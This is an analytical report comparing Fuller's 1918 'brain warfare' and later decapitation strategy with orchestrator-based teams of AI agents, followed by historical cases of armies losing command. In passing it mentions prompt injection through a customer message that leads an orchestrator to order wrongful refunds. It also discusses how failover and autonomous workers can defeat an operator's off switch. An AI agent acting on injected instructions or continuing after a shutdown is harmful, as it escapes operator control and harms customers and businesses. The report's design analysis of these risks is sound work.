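# Fuller's "brain warfare" and multi-agent AI: is the central orchestrator the fragile point?

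## How teams of AI agents are organised, and the question Fuller's idea raises

In 1918 the British army officer J.F.C. Fuller proposed defeating the German army by striking its headquarters instead of wearing down its troops. He later called the idea behind this scheme, known as Plan 1919, "brain warfare". Many companies now run teams of AI agents that, like an army, have a central command. A single program, the orchestrator, divides a job among the agents and gives each its orders. If disabling the headquarters can defeat an army, can disabling the orchestrator stop or break a team of AI agents?

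The comparison with Fuller is this report's own, though others have made similar ones. *The Digital Battle Staff*, a self-published essay, likens orchestrators to the staffs of the Napoleonic and Prussian armies. *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, discusses how exposed centralised American staffs are to Chinese cyber, electronic and long-range attack, but the headquarters it describes consists of officers who use AI agents. Such an analogy can suggest predictions but is not evidence for them. Unlike an army whose headquarters has been destroyed, a software team can often restore its orchestrator from a saved copy.

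### Agents, orchestrators and workers

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI agent as an AI system that observes an environment and acts on it, often to achieve a set goal. Most of today's agents have a large language model at their core. The model alone produces only text. To act, it writes a request to use a tool, such as one that looks up an order or issues a payment, and ordinary software around the model carries out the request and returns the result. The model uses the result to write its next step, and this cycle repeats until the model's output indicates that the task is complete.

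Weber (2026), in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, counts any component that takes a prompt and returns a response as an agent, with or without tools, while other writers reserve the word for systems that plan or that steer their own execution. Under either definition, the surrounding software holds the passwords and makes the payments, so the model can act only through that software. Weber also points out that an agent is defined by its prompt and that the model behind it is in principle interchangeable. Changing an agent's role can therefore take little more than a new prompt, whereas an army cannot turn a private into a chief of staff by handing over new instructions.

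An orchestrator is the agent or program that splits a task, assigns the parts to other agents, called workers, and combines their results. It typically writes the workers' prompts, and several workers may run at once. Orchestrators vary widely in how much they do. The simplest kind, which Weber calls a router, matches each incoming request to one of a fixed list of tasks and calls the worker for that task. A planner does more. It draws up a plan, reads what the workers send back, revises the plan and delegates again. A router can be replaced with an identical one at little loss, but a planner halfway through a long job is harder to replace because it holds the current plan and the workers' results so far.

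From here on, this report uses an invented example in which a retailer handles refund requests with an orchestrator and five workers. One worker reads the customer's message and extracts the complaint, one looks up the order, one compares the claim with the refund policy, one sends the money, and one drafts the reply. Only the payment worker can send money. The orchestrator receives each request, assigns the tasks, decides their order, and combines the answers. The documentation for Agent Framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building such teams, has a similar example, a support desk with a triage agent and specialists for refunds, orders and returns.

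The payment worker in this team receives an instruction to pay a customer a certain sum. It may be unable to tell whether the policy worker ever approved the claim, since delegates, as Reid and colleagues observe, generally have no view of the full task. The fear that the orchestrator is the fragile point starts from this limited view. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that the orchestrator's failure has a larger "blast radius" than one worker's because the orchestrator owns the state of the whole task. This design judgement is plausible, but it does not establish how much damage the failure would do or how long the damage would last.

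Central coordination is common. Weber found that orchestrators and routers were the most frequent arrangements in 2025 among the deployed systems that one platform, LangChain, had described in published case studies. Companies choose which systems to write up, so the finding can't establish what percentage of all systems are centrally coordinated. *InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which presents a debugging tool for centrally coordinated teams, also describes the design as popular.

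### Star, chain and mesh

Most teams of AI agents use one of three layouts, according to *PANDA* (Laws and Nita-Rotaru, 2026), which presents a system that can arrange its agents in any of them. The layouts differ in which agents exchange messages with each other and in where the plan is kept. The second difference matters more to what happens when a team loses an agent.

In a star, the outer agents, called leaves, each connect only to one hub. A current example is the Magentic pattern in Agent Framework, which reached a stable release in July 2026. Microsoft's *Agent Framework’s Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026) describes a manager agent that turns a goal into a plan, assigns work to specialists, checks a progress ledger after each round and revises the plan when the team stalls. The developer picks the specialists and sets limits (in the published sample, ten rounds, three stalls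 and two restarts), and the manager decides the rest. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes a larger system of roughly the same shape in the company's coding tool. Claude breaks a job into subtasks, sends them to subagents in parallel and returns a single answer. One job used hundreds of agents to translate a codebase from the programming language Zig into Rust.

The hub of a star holds the plan and the record of progress. Laws and Nita-Rotaru write this record as

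S = (P, D, O, F)

where P is the plan, D the set of completed subtasks, O their saved outputs and F the subtasks in flight, meaning assigned and not yet finished. For one customer of the refund team, P might be the five steps, D the reading of the message and the order lookup, O the complaint and the order details, and F the policy check. If the orchestrator disappears and nobody has a copy of S, all of this goes with it. F is the awkward part when the subtask in flight is the payment. The money may leave the account with nothing left to record that it did.

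In a chain, each agent exchanges messages only with the one before it and the one after. Microsoft's version, called Sequential, runs agents one after another in a defined order. The refund team would suit a chain, from the worker that reads the message to the one that drafts the reply, and would need no orchestrator for routine cases. In the chain that Laws and Nita-Rotaru built, each agent passes on the plan with the work and may rewrite the remaining part. No single agent commands the rest, but a failure at any point holds up every agent after it.

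A mesh connects every agent to every other. Six agents need five links in a star or a chain and fifteen in a mesh. The Handoff pattern in Agent Framework is a mesh with no orchestrator. Microsoft explains that an agent that meets a question outside its field passes the whole conversation to another agent, which takes full ownership of the task. Every agent broadcasts its messages, but not its tool calls, to all the others, so each has the conversation if its turn comes. In a refund team on this pattern, the other agents would receive whatever the payment worker wrote to the customer, but not the payment request itself. The team also has a single entry point, because one agent, usually triage, receives the customer's first message. In the *PANDA* mesh, by contrast, agents propose rival plans and vote until one remains, and each agent keeps all of S.

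*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) separates who may message whom from who decides. It represents messaging permissions as a directed graph, in which an arrow from agent u to agent v means that u may send messages to v. Authority is a separate list that names, for each kind of decision, either one agent or a rule such as a vote. Two teams can therefore have the same graph but different agents in charge. In handoff, for example, messages always go to every agent, but only one agent controls the conversation at a time, and that control passes between agents.

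The difference between message routes and control probably explains why specialists classify the same system differently. Laws and Nita-Rotaru classify AgentNet, a research system without a central controller, as a chain, while *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of the field by Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), describes its agents as fully connected. Both descriptions are partly right, because each agent starts with information about all the others, and each task then passes from agent to agent.

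Many real teams combine different structures. Some are trees, in which orchestrators report to a higher orchestrator. The experimental "agent teams" in Claude Code have a lead that assigns tasks and combines results, as in a star. But the teammates also message one another directly, and a user can address any of them without going through the lead. Anthropic warns that these teams have known limitations in resuming sessions and shutting down.

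One practical reason to keep a central orchestrator is that agents coordinating as equals, with no arbiter, can deadlock when they compete for the same resource, according to *Multi-agent orchestration*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS. Engineers usually keep a fragile centre and make it replaceable. In failover, another component automatically takes over the work of one that has failed. The replacement can resume from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the task's plan and progress.

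### Silent, wrong or cut off

A command node is any component whose loss leaves the others without direction, such as a headquarters, an orchestrator, or a server that issues commands to a network of machines. "Loss" covers three events, and an operator prepared for one may have no defence against another.

The orchestrator can stop working if its process crashes or someone switches it off, and the workers then receive no further instructions. In the refund team, new requests pile up, though a worker that already has an assignment may well finish it.

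The orchestrator can give wrong orders while running normally and responding to every health check. If it misreads the policy, or an attacker has planted instructions in a customer's message, it may tell the payment worker to refund people who are owed nothing. This is harder to notice than an orchestrator that stops responding. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* expects a design to handle three kinds of failure: an agent that does not respond, one that returns malformed output and one that persistently disagrees. A clear, well-formed order to pay the wrong person shows none of these symptoms.

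A network fault can also cut off a correctly running orchestrator from some or all of its workers. To the workers, this looks exactly like a crash, because the messages stop in both cases. Laws and Nita-Rotaru group crashes and network breaks as infrastructure failures, separate from orchestration failures, which include faulty workers as well as faulty orchestrators. This grouping makes sense for getting a task finished, but it hides a danger for the refund team. Suppose a monitoring program concludes that the orchestrator has crashed and starts a replacement. If the original is only cut off from the monitor and can still reach the payment worker, the team now has two orchestrators, and each may order the same refund.

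### The operator who wants to stop the team and the operator who wants it to survive

A fragile orchestrator can be a convenience or a fault, depending on what the operator is worried about. An operator who has just discovered a run of wrongful refunds wants one switch that halts everything, and a team that collapses without its orchestrator seems to provide one. But if the worry is power cuts or intruders, the operator wants the team to keep working when any single part fails, including the orchestrator.

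The people who want to be able to stop a system of agents are often the same people who want it to recover from failures. AWS's *Accelerating agentic AI innovation with Unified Operations* recommends, within a few lines, an emergency off switch, hard limits on tool calls, spending and session length, and regular snapshots of each session so that interrupted work can resume partway through. These measures are compatible, provided the off switch acts where the recovery system cannot undo it.

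In one of Microsoft's examples, a refund waits for a person's approval, which may come hours or days later. The framework saves a checkpoint, and the program can exit. When the program restarts from that checkpoint, the refund is still pending. A retailer would want this after a crash, but killing the program to get rid of the refund would only postpone the decision.

Advice on keeping the orchestrator running can make the agents even harder to stop. AWS warns that "a control plane that fails takes every agent with it", referring to the software that coordinates the agents. Its remedies include spare capacity in separate data centres, durable records of progress, and agents that finish the work they have in hand during a brief outage. If the refund team adopted the last of these, the payment worker would keep sending refunds already assigned to it after the orchestrator went down. Customers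 would then get their money on time during an accidental outage, but fraudulent refunds would also go out even if the operator had shut down the orchestrator to stop them.

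## What Fuller argued, and four predictions drawn from it

Fuller was a staff officer with the British Tank Corps when the German army broke through the British Fifth Army in March 1918. During the retreat he watched one headquarters after another pull back, from army level down to brigade, taking tens of thousands of soldiers with them. He recalled the scene in *The Conduct of War* (1961) and concluded that "without a directing brain an army is reduced to a mob". He had first thought of using tanks against the enemy's command in the summer of 1917, and the retreat led him to develop the idea fully.

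He also drew on an ancient model, Alexander the Great's battles at Issus and Arbela. Alexander's infantry held the Persian army in place while his cavalry charged at King Darius, on whose will the whole army depended. Fuller thought a fairly small force of fast tanks could do the same to a modern general staff.

### Plan 1919

In May 1918 Fuller set out the idea in a long memorandum, "Strategical Paralysis as the Object of the Decisive Attack". It later became known as Plan 1919, after the year of the offensive he had in mind. A paper he submitted that spring on how the "speed and circuit" (speed and range) of the Medium D tank would affect attacks is probably the same document under an earlier title. Fuller wanted a tank that could reach 20 miles an hour, travel 150 to 200 miles and cross a 14-foot gap.

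The attack had three stages. In the first, squadrons of Medium D tanks would set off without warning for the German headquarters and capture or scatter their staffs. Fuller counted nine German army headquarters on the Western Front, on average eighteen miles behind the line, with corps and divisional headquarters much closer. At top speed a Medium D would have covered eighteen miles in just under an hour, though no tank could have kept that speed across trenches and shell holes. Meanwhile, every available bomber would attack supply and road centres. Other aircraft would guide the tanks, bring them petrol and ammunition, and carry messages. They would also fly the tank brigade commanders over the battle so the commanders could see where to send their reserves.

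In the second stage, heavy tanks, infantry and artillery would attack the front, aiming for the belt about 10,000 yards deep that held the German guns. Fuller wanted this assault to wait until the raid on the headquarters had disorganised the troops in the line. In the third stage, light tanks, cavalry and infantry in trucks would chase the retreating Germans to keep them from forming a new line.

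The scheme called for about 5,000 tanks, according to The National Interest's *Germany Almost Became The Victim of the World's First Blitzkrieg*. Britain had used about 450 at Amiens in August 1918. The fast tank did not yet exist. According to History of War's *Medium D tank*, the army ordered ten prototypes before the war ended, and a modified older tank reached 20 miles an hour only in 1919. Fuller recorded that the first Medium D, finished that year, fell short of its specification. The armistice of November 1918 had already made the plan unnecessary, so nobody tried it in the form he proposed.

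Fuller wanted the bombers to hit roads and supplies but to spare the lines that carried German orders and reports, an instruction that summaries of the plan often leave out. "The signal communication should not be destroyed", he wrote in the text printed in his 1936 memoirs, because he wanted the Germans to spread the confusion themselves. He expected bad news to cause confusion and confusion to cause panic. A division that hears nothing from above may hold its ground on its last orders, but it may run if a frightened officer telephones to report tanks at corps headquarters.

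The retreat that inspired Fuller fits this instruction better than it fits the rest of the plan. The British headquarters he watched in March 1918 still existed and could still give orders, and by his own account these panic-stricken headquarters pulled the soldiers back. He had seen the harm done by a command that made bad decisions, and from this he inferred what would happen to an army that had lost its command, which is a different case.

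### Body warfare, brain warfare and three premises

Fuller used the terms "body warfare" and "brain warfare" in his 1956 history of Western warfare and again in *The Conduct of War* (1961). Body warfare wears an army down by killing, wounding and capturing its soldiers, while brain warfare disables its power of command. He compared the first to slowly bleeding to death from many wounds and the second to a shot through the brain. The 1961 book lists both terms among the main points of the 1918 memorandum, but Fuller wrote that summary four decades later and may have added the labels after 1918.

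The argument has three premises. The first is that an army's fighting power lies in its organisation. If so, an attacker can destroy that power while leaving most of the soldiers alive and armed.

The second premise is that the organisation depends on one directing will. Fuller placed this will in the staffs of the army, corps and divisional headquarters, so the "brain" was spread over many buildings. He predicted that the troops would collapse in "little more than a matter of hours" if the attackers suddenly removed these staffs from a wide sector of the front. The suddenness and the width both matter. If the tanks took only one headquarters, neighbouring ones could take over its divisions.

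The third premise is that an attacker can reach the directing will and that the defender cannot quickly replace it. Fuller supported the first half with the range of his tank and the distances to the headquarters. He left the second half unstated, but the plan fails without it. Let c be the time a leaderless force takes to fall into disorder, a the further time the attackers need to exploit that disorder, and r the time the defenders need to restore command, counted from the moment of the strike. The plan can work only if

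c + a < r

Fuller put c at a few hours. In 1918 r could easily have been longer, since new staff officers would have had to travel to the sector, locate their units and win the confidence of people who had never met them. In the refund team, r may be a few seconds. If a replacement orchestrator starts from a complete checkpoint before the workers have finished their current subtasks, the team may never fall into disorder.

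Fuller's wider theory of war gives some reason to expect defenders to shorten r. He believed that every improvement in weapons eventually meets a counter-improvement that makes it obsolete, according to an essay by the historian Brian Holden Reid reprinted in *Strategic Studies* (Mahnken and Maiolo, 2008). Fuller also expected generals in mechanised wars to travel with their fighting troops, which would make them harder to find than a staff in a building eighteen miles back. A spare orchestrator in a second data centre is a similar counter-improvement.

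In 1943 Fuller retreated from part of the theory, calling his belief that demoralisation would replace destruction as the aim of warfare an "overstatement". Holden Reid goes further, concluding from the campaigns of the Second World War that Fuller exaggerated the moral effect of attacking the opposing commander's mind.

### From Liddell Hart to Warden's five rings

Basil Liddell Hart, another British veteran of the First World War, became the best-known advocate of paralysis after Fuller. "A strategist should think in terms of paralysing, not of killing", he wrote. He reasoned that killing a soldier removes only one man, while terrifying him spreads fear to others, and that a commander who loses his nerve can cancel the fighting power of everyone under him.

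Holden Reid shows that Fuller and Liddell Hart, whom writers often treat as a pair, disagreed about battle. Liddell Hart looked for ways to avoid it. Fuller thought an army had to fight to pin the enemy's front in place, since otherwise the enemy could turn on the force in its rear. In a 1929 letter he warned Liddell Hart against treating the indirect approach as a cure-all and called it "a necessary evil". Likewise, the raid on the headquarters in Plan 1919 was meant to make the frontal assault easier. Fuller never proposed to leave the German army alone afterwards and trust it to stay harmless.

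Early air-power theorists adopted the goal of paralysis but chose different targets. Hugh Trenchard, who led the Royal Air Force in the 1920s, wanted to paralyse munitions production and transport. Fadok's *John Boyd and John Warden* (1994), a thesis written at the US Air Force's school for strategists, describes how these two American colonels later moved the target from industry to command.

John Warden took the idea of attacking command from Fuller, whose book on Alexander convinced him as a cadet that such "decapitation" was an effective way to defeat armed forces. He later modelled a state as five concentric rings. From the centre outwards, in falling order of importance, they are leadership, organic essentials (what the state cannot run without, such as energy), infrastructure, the population and the armed forces. Warden argued that an air force should strike all the rings at nearly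 the same time, with leadership as the main target. If leaders are out of reach, damage to the outer rings can still put pressure on them and cause partial paralysis. In 1990 his planning staff used the model to design an air campaign against Iraq.

Each ring divides into five smaller rings, including a leadership ring of its own, and the planner keeps dividing until he or she finds the part whose loss would stop the rest. Some agent teams are nested in a similar way, with orchestrators that report to a higher orchestrator. A planner using Warden's method on such a team would find command nodes at every level and would have to decide how far down to go.

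Warden also proposed a formula:

combat effectiveness = physical strength × moral strength

If the physical factor falls to zero, so does the product, however high morale is. Warden used this to justify ignoring morale, about which he admitted knowing "almost nothing". This makes his theory easier to apply to software than Fuller's, because software has no morale. But it also removes panic, which Fuller expected to spread the damage from a German headquarters to the trenches. Without panic, the case for attacking the centre rests only on how much the other parts depend on it.

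Fadok doubts that leadership is always the most valuable target, however "seductive" the comparison with a brain may be. Other parts, or the links between them, may matter more. He also objects that Warden imagines an enemy who does not respond, while real opponents react to attacks. This objection applies especially to software, where a monitoring program can detect the loss of an orchestrator and start another without waiting for a person.

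### Boyd, and the attack on links

John Boyd, a former fighter pilot, argued that paralysis arises in the process of making decisions. In his account, every person and organisation repeats a cycle of four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. The side that completes the cycle faster and more accurately keeps changing the situation, so the slower side's decisions come too late to fit it. Confusion builds up until the slower side can no longer cope, even if its headquarters is undamaged.

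Fadok objects that the slower side may not care about speed. Mao Zedong, for example, planned a long war against Japan because he expected time to favour China. Similarly, losing an agent team's orchestrator for ten minutes may ruin a live customer conversation but make no difference to an overnight job.

Boyd also proposed attacking the connections between an enemy's centres of power instead of the centres, which would survive but could no longer cooperate. This seems to contradict Fuller's order to leave the German signal lines alone. Fuller later imagined aircraft "destroying the hostile communications and bases", but soldiers also use "communications" for supply routes, so he may not have changed his mind about signals. Which method does more harm probably depends on the orders the links carry. Cutting them deprives troops of sound orders, but it may protect the troops from the orders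 of a headquarters in panic.

For one's own side, Boyd recommended that the commander decide what to do and why, and that subordinates decide how. Troops who know the purpose of an operation can continue for some time without hearing from headquarters. Some worker agents receive a single instruction and have nothing to do once they have carried it out, while others receive a broad goal and the tools to pursue it. Cutting off the orchestrator should affect these two kinds of worker quite differently, even if the diagrams of their teams look identical.

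In 1994 Fadok forecast how the theory would change if armed forces followed businesses, which seemed to be replacing hierarchies with "networks of semi-autonomous agents (or agencies)". By agents he meant people and offices. Cooperation between equals would matter more than orders from above, so attackers would shift their attention from vertical command channels to horizontal information channels, and the leadership at the centre of Warden's rings would matter less and less. He cited the futurist Alvin Toffler's expectation that the military would be the last kind of organisation to make the change.

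The forecast describes some software teams fairly well. In a handoff team, which has no orchestrator, every agent broadcasts its messages to all the others, and an attacker could disrupt the work by corrupting or blocking those broadcasts. But central coordination is common, and Warden's choice of target remains the natural first guess for teams that use it.

### Four predictions for a team of agents

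If Fuller's argument also holds for software, with an orchestrator in place of the headquarters, it yields four predictions:

1. Losing the command node does more damage than losing any other node.
2. The damage outlasts the time needed to replace the command node.
3. Intact links spread a disordered command's errors.
4. Once command is gone, the rest stops acting.

Any of these predictions can be true while the others are false, and operators already make decisions that depend on them. An operator who plans to stop a team by killing its orchestrator is relying on prediction 4, and one who trusts failover to keep the team working is assuming that prediction 2 is false.

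Prediction 1 comes from the premise that an organisation depends on one directing will. A tester can remove each component in turn and compare the team's output with its output when complete. For a component v, let the loss be

L(v) = 1 − (output without v) / (output of the complete team)

The prediction holds if L is larger for the command node than for every other component. Whether it holds can depend on what the tester counts as output. Only the payment worker in the refund team can send money, so if output means refunds paid, L equals 1 whether the team loses the payment worker or the orchestrator, and the prediction fails. If output also includes rejected claims and replies to customers, losing the orchestrator does more damage, because a team without its payment worker can still reject invalid claims and reply to the customers who made them. A worker that commands no other agents can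 therefore be as critical as the orchestrator if it has a unique tool or password.

Prediction 2 depends on Fuller's unstated assumption that command is slow to rebuild. Let r again be the time until a replacement is running, and let d be the time until output returns to normal. Fuller would expect d to exceed r. Suppose the refund orchestrator crashes and a new one starts ten seconds later. The prediction is wrong if the team processes refunds at its usual rate as soon as the new orchestrator starts, and right if the new orchestrator spends the next hour working out which customers the payment worker has already paid. Even a good replacement will probably have a short queue to clear, so a small gap between d and r would be weak evidence for Fuller's assumption. A large gap would be stronger evidence, especially if it remained when the replacement had a recent checkpoint.

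Prediction 3 comes from Fuller's order to spare the signal lines, and it concerns an orchestrator that is still running but wrong. To test it, someone could run two copies of a team with the same faulty orchestrator, cut the orchestrator's links to the workers in one copy, and count the workers' errors in both. Workers that receive no orders obviously cannot carry out bad ones, but it is less clear how far an error would travel and whether any worker would catch it. Fuller relied on fear to spread bad news, but errors can spread through software without it, because a worker can treat a false statement in its instructions as fact and build its answer on it.

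Prediction 4 has the weakest basis in Fuller's own writing. His argument supports paralysis in the narrower sense that the parts survive but can no longer act together. Comparing an army to a man shot through the brain, who drops at once, suggests that the army would do the same. But Fuller also wrote that an army without a directing brain becomes a mob, and a mob keeps moving. He also planned a full assault and a pursuit after the headquarters had fallen, which he would hardly have needed against soldiers who had stopped.

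For the refund team, this difference determines whether shutting down the orchestrator works as an off switch. The team loses its coordination either way, but the money stays in the account only if the payment worker also stops sending the refunds it already has. A test of prediction 4 therefore has to count effects, meaning actions that change something outside the agent system, such as payments and sent emails. Checking that the agents have stopped messaging each other is not enough, because a worker can keep paying customers without messaging its teammates.

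## What happened to armies and armed groups that lost their command

Nobody ever carried out Plan 1919, so the evidence for Fuller's idea has to come from other campaigns. That evidence is hard to interpret because an army that loses a headquarters has usually suffered other losses at about the same time, such as men, guns or control of the air, and any of these could explain its collapse. For each case, it helps to ask what the attackers hit, how long the force went without command, and what else had gone wrong.

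Venable (2020), in *Paralysis in Peer Conflict?*, reviews a century of such cases and argues that most campaigns theorists present as models of paralysis relied on killing soldiers and destroying equipment on a large scale. She criticises American doctrine for treating paralysis as an established effect when nobody has validated it in a war between equals, and for supporting the claim with short anecdotes that lack context. She does not object to manoeuvre itself.

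### Three campaigns behind the theory

On 21 March 1918 the German bombardment hit British headquarters and telephone exchanges as well as trenches and guns, so the offensive that impressed Fuller was partly an attack on command. In places the British fell back about forty miles in two weeks, but the disorder didn't last. Five days into the battle the Allies appointed the French general Ferdinand Foch to coordinate their armies, and they came out of the crisis with a more unified command than they had before.

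By early April the attack had stalled. Venable puts German losses in the spring offensives at 239,000, only 9,000 fewer than those of the British and French, and the captured ground left the Germans with a longer front and exposed flanks. The defenders fell into disorder quickly, but German infantry on foot outran its guns and supplies and took too long to exploit the disorder, so a was too large for c + a < r to hold. Fuller could fairly have replied that fast tanks would shrink a, and France in 1940 seems to support him.

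In May 1940 German armoured divisions came through the Ardennes forest, crossed the Meuse and reached the Channel a week later, which cut off the best Allied armies in Belgium. General Maurice Gamelin's supreme headquarters near Paris stayed intact but gave its orders too late. The French government dismissed him in the middle of the battle. His successor, Maxime Weygand, wanted to see the situation for himself first, so he suspended the counter-attack Gamelin had just ordered. The French lost effective command for several days, partly through their own actions.

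Venable also cites a simpler explanation from the historian Ernest May, who stressed that the Allies had failed to expect a thrust through the Ardennes. An army with its best divisions in the wrong place is in trouble even if its headquarters is brilliant. Small Wars Journal's *The Rise and Decline of Strategic Paralysis* (2011) treats 1940 as an exception and says that for every campaign like it, ten became contests of attrition. The ratio is a figure of speech, but the essay has good examples. In 1941 the Germans encircled and destroyed one Soviet army after another, and the Soviet Union kept raising new ones.

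John Slessor, a Royal Air Force officer who had written about paralysing armies between the wars, got the chance to try it in Italy in 1944. He had doubted that an enemy has a "single" centre whose loss would be decisive, with the possible exception of London, and therefore wanted aircraft to paralyse the movement of troops. He also thought that destroying an army's headquarters at a critical moment would go a long way towards paralysing that army. Fuller had told his bombers to spare the signal lines, but Slessor called the cables the army's nerves and wanted to stop the messages.

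Early in 1944 Slessor became deputy commander of the Allied air forces in the Mediterranean. The Germans held a line south of Rome that several ground attacks had failed to break. Airmen argued that bombing the supply routes would defeat them, but after many air attacks the Germans were still there. The line broke in May, when the Allies attacked on the ground with large reinforcements, in better weather, and with infantry following close behind the artillery fire. Slessor attributed the breakthrough to the confusion his aircraft had spread. Venable grants that the bombing paralysed the Germans to some extent but gives more weight to slow attrition. Because the bombers mainly attacked supplies and reinforcements, the campaign is a weak test of what happens when an army loses its headquarters.

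### One headquarters destroyed: La Caine, June 1944

A much clearer test of Fuller's idea came in Normandy on 10 June 1944, four days after the Allied landings. British codebreakers and radio direction-finders had traced Panzer Group West, the headquarters in charge of the German tank divisions around Caen, to a château at La Caine. That evening about forty Typhoon fighter-bombers and seventy Mitchell bombers attacked it. They killed the chief of staff and most of the other staff officers, destroyed the signals equipment and slightly wounded the commander, General Leo Geyr von Schweppenburg.

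Panzer Group West did not return to duty until 28 June, eighteen days later, but the tank divisions had a commander again within hours. Early on 11 June the German Seventh Army gave the sector back to the 1st SS Panzer Corps, which had run it until a day or two earlier and already knew the ground and the units. So r was eighteen days for the specialised staff and a few hours for basic command. Which figure mattered depends on what the Germans were about to do.

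According to the chapter *Normandy* in Canada's official history of the campaign, Geyr had planned a limited attack on the Canadian front with parts of two panzer divisions, but had to cancel it on 10 June, before the raid. The Allies were landing troops too fast and he had too few of his own. By this account, the raid ruled out only a second attempt in the following days, although popular accounts credit it with stopping an armoured counter-offensive.

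German command was also working poorly before it was bombed. The two main German attacks of 8 June were apparently uncoordinated, and battalions went into battle piecemeal as they arrived. On D-Day, the chain of command was intact but took about ten hours to release the tank divisions in the high command's reserve. The headquarters in France asked for them at 4:45 a.m. and got permission to use them only in mid-afternoon. One story is that nobody dared to wake Hitler, though his valet later denied it.

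The Allies also did not break through while the staff was missing. British tanks reached Villers-Bocage, south-west of Caen, on 13 June, but a newly arrived panzer division drove them out the same day. The Germans finally launched a large armoured counter-attack on 29 June, with Panzer Group West back in command, and Allied fire from land, sea and air stopped it within two days. This suggests that Allied firepower held the Germans back more than the lack of a staff did. The comparison is imperfect because the Allies were far stronger by then and the German command had just been disrupted again. The commander of the Seventh Army had died of a heart attack the day before the attack, and his successor had to leave the corps that was about to carry it out.

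The German command system was working when it passed on the most damaging German error of that month. The high command still believed that a second landing would come near the Strait of Dover, so it held large forces there. According to *Normandy*, those divisions might have changed the outcome. The Allies did far more harm by deceiving the German high command than by killing one of its staffs. The episode supports the third of the four predictions drawn from Fuller, that intact links spread the errors of a disordered command.

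### Iraq in 1991 and 2003

The American air campaign of 1991 put Warden's theory into practice. *Baghdad. The Urban Sanctuary in Desert Storm?* (1997) lists the bombs that F-117 stealth aircraft dropped on leadership sites in the city: 42 on presidential sites, 52 on government and intelligence sites and 32 on military ones. Saddam Hussein survived and ruled for another twelve years. The Gulf War Air Power Survey, which the US Air Force commissioned after the war, concluded that the attacks on leadership and communications fell short of some airmen's hopes of overthrowing the regime or completely cutting Baghdad off from its forces. According to the USAF Academy Department of History, the Survey's researchers had no access to Iraqi records, so they had to judge the damage to Iraqi command from outside.

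According to Venable, most scholars of air power accept that paralysis played an important part in the victory, but they disagree about where it happened. Some place it in Baghdad, as Warden intended, and others among the troops in Kuwait, who had been bombed for more than five weeks. The political scientist Daryl Press offers a simpler explanation, overmatch. American forces were at their peak in number and quality after the Reagan build-up, and on this view they would have crushed the Iraqi army even without paralysis.

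Once the ground attack began, Republican Guard divisions moved to block the American flanking attack, and Baghdad ordered a retreat from Kuwait that many units carried out. Units that stood and fought lost badly. If the bombing had paralysed the Iraqi high command, the army should have been unable to react, so the evidence favours Press on that point. It doesn't show how much the bombing had weakened the conscripts at the front, who surrendered in very large numbers.

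The 2003 Iraq war opened with a failed attempt to kill Saddam Hussein. Human Rights Watch, in *Off Target* (2003), counted fifty acknowledged American air strikes on Iraqi leaders and found that none killed its intended target. An army that drove to Baghdad still brought down the regime in three weeks. *The Rise and Decline of Strategic Paralysis* explains that paralysis seemed to work because the regime was brittle, with paranoid and corrupt leaders and a hollow army.

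The collapse came after fifty misses, so it is hard to credit to the killing of leaders. But the misses don't show what fifty hits would have done, and even they may have had some effect, because a leader who keeps moving between hiding places can't command well.

### Iran in 2026, and units that had their orders in advance

American and Israeli forces killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in the first hour of the war on 28 February 2026, according to AFP's *The Iranian leaders killed in Israeli-US war* (2026), and went on to kill a whole tier of the country's political and military leaders. Iran quickly replaced the dead and kept fighting. The United States and Iran announced a deal to halt the war on 15 June, fifteen weeks after the first strike.

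An interim council took over almost at once, and Khamenei's son Mojtaba became supreme leader about a week after the strike. Bocconi University's *Decapitation Without Collapse* points out that Khamenei was 86 and that Iran had been preparing for a transition since its earlier twelve-day war with Israel. Several other bodies also held power, including the Guardian Council, the intelligence services and the Revolutionary Guards, the force that protects the regime.

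Hafezi and McDowall (2026), in *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability*, reported in July that the new leader's whereabouts had been a mystery since his appointment and that he had not sent even a written message to his father's main funeral ceremonies. The strikes had changed who governed, but the government kept functioning and fought for over three months under a leader nobody saw. Vatanka (2026), in *Decapitation strikes unlikely to topple Iran’s regime*, thought the succession mattered less than the Revolutionary Guards becoming even more powerful.

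Iran had also organised its forces to survive such a strike. It relied on delegated command, which Boyd recommended. Units know the aim in advance and choose the method themselves. The German army called its version *Auftragstaktik*, or mission-type tactics. Iran's version is the "mosaic defence", which General Mohammad Jafari introduced in 2005, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The research centre CAPSS (2026) describes thirty-one provincial commands of the Revolutionary Guards, each with its own intelligence service, missiles, drones and supplies. Each can act on general instructions without waiting for Tehran.

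Iranian forces attacked Oman, which had been mediating between Iran and the United States. In an interview on the second day of the war, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said, "What happened in Oman was not our choice." He said the units were isolated and were following general instructions they had received in advance (Arab Times, *Iran’s military units are acting independently*, 2026). The Soufan Center (2026) took the episode as a hint that semi-autonomous units were operating with little communication from the top.

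Araghchi had an obvious motive for saying this, since it cleared his government of blame for attacking a friendly state. The National (2026) reported that he was also boasting at the time that bombing the capital had no effect on Iran's ability to fight. Bocconi University drew the opposite conclusion from the first days of the war, reading Iran's rapid counter-attacks as a sign that its command was intact. In both accounts the units kept firing, which is hard to reconcile with prediction 4, that the rest stops acting once command is gone.

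If Araghchi was telling the truth, the attack on Oman also shows a drawback of delegation. A government that has prepared its units to fight without orders may be unable to reach them when it wants them to stop or to spare a particular target. A worker agent with a broad goal and its own tools poses the same problem for its operator.

Acting without orders can also go wrong in a more ordinary way. On 11 June 1944 the German 21st Panzer Division, hard pressed west of the river Orne, told most of its units on the east bank to cross to the west, although they were under another army's command. By the time the army group had reversed the order, Allied troops had pushed forward and enlarged their bridgehead. The decision made sense for the division, but the division had no authority over the wider sector and, it seems, no clear view of it.

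### Counting the groups that lost their leaders

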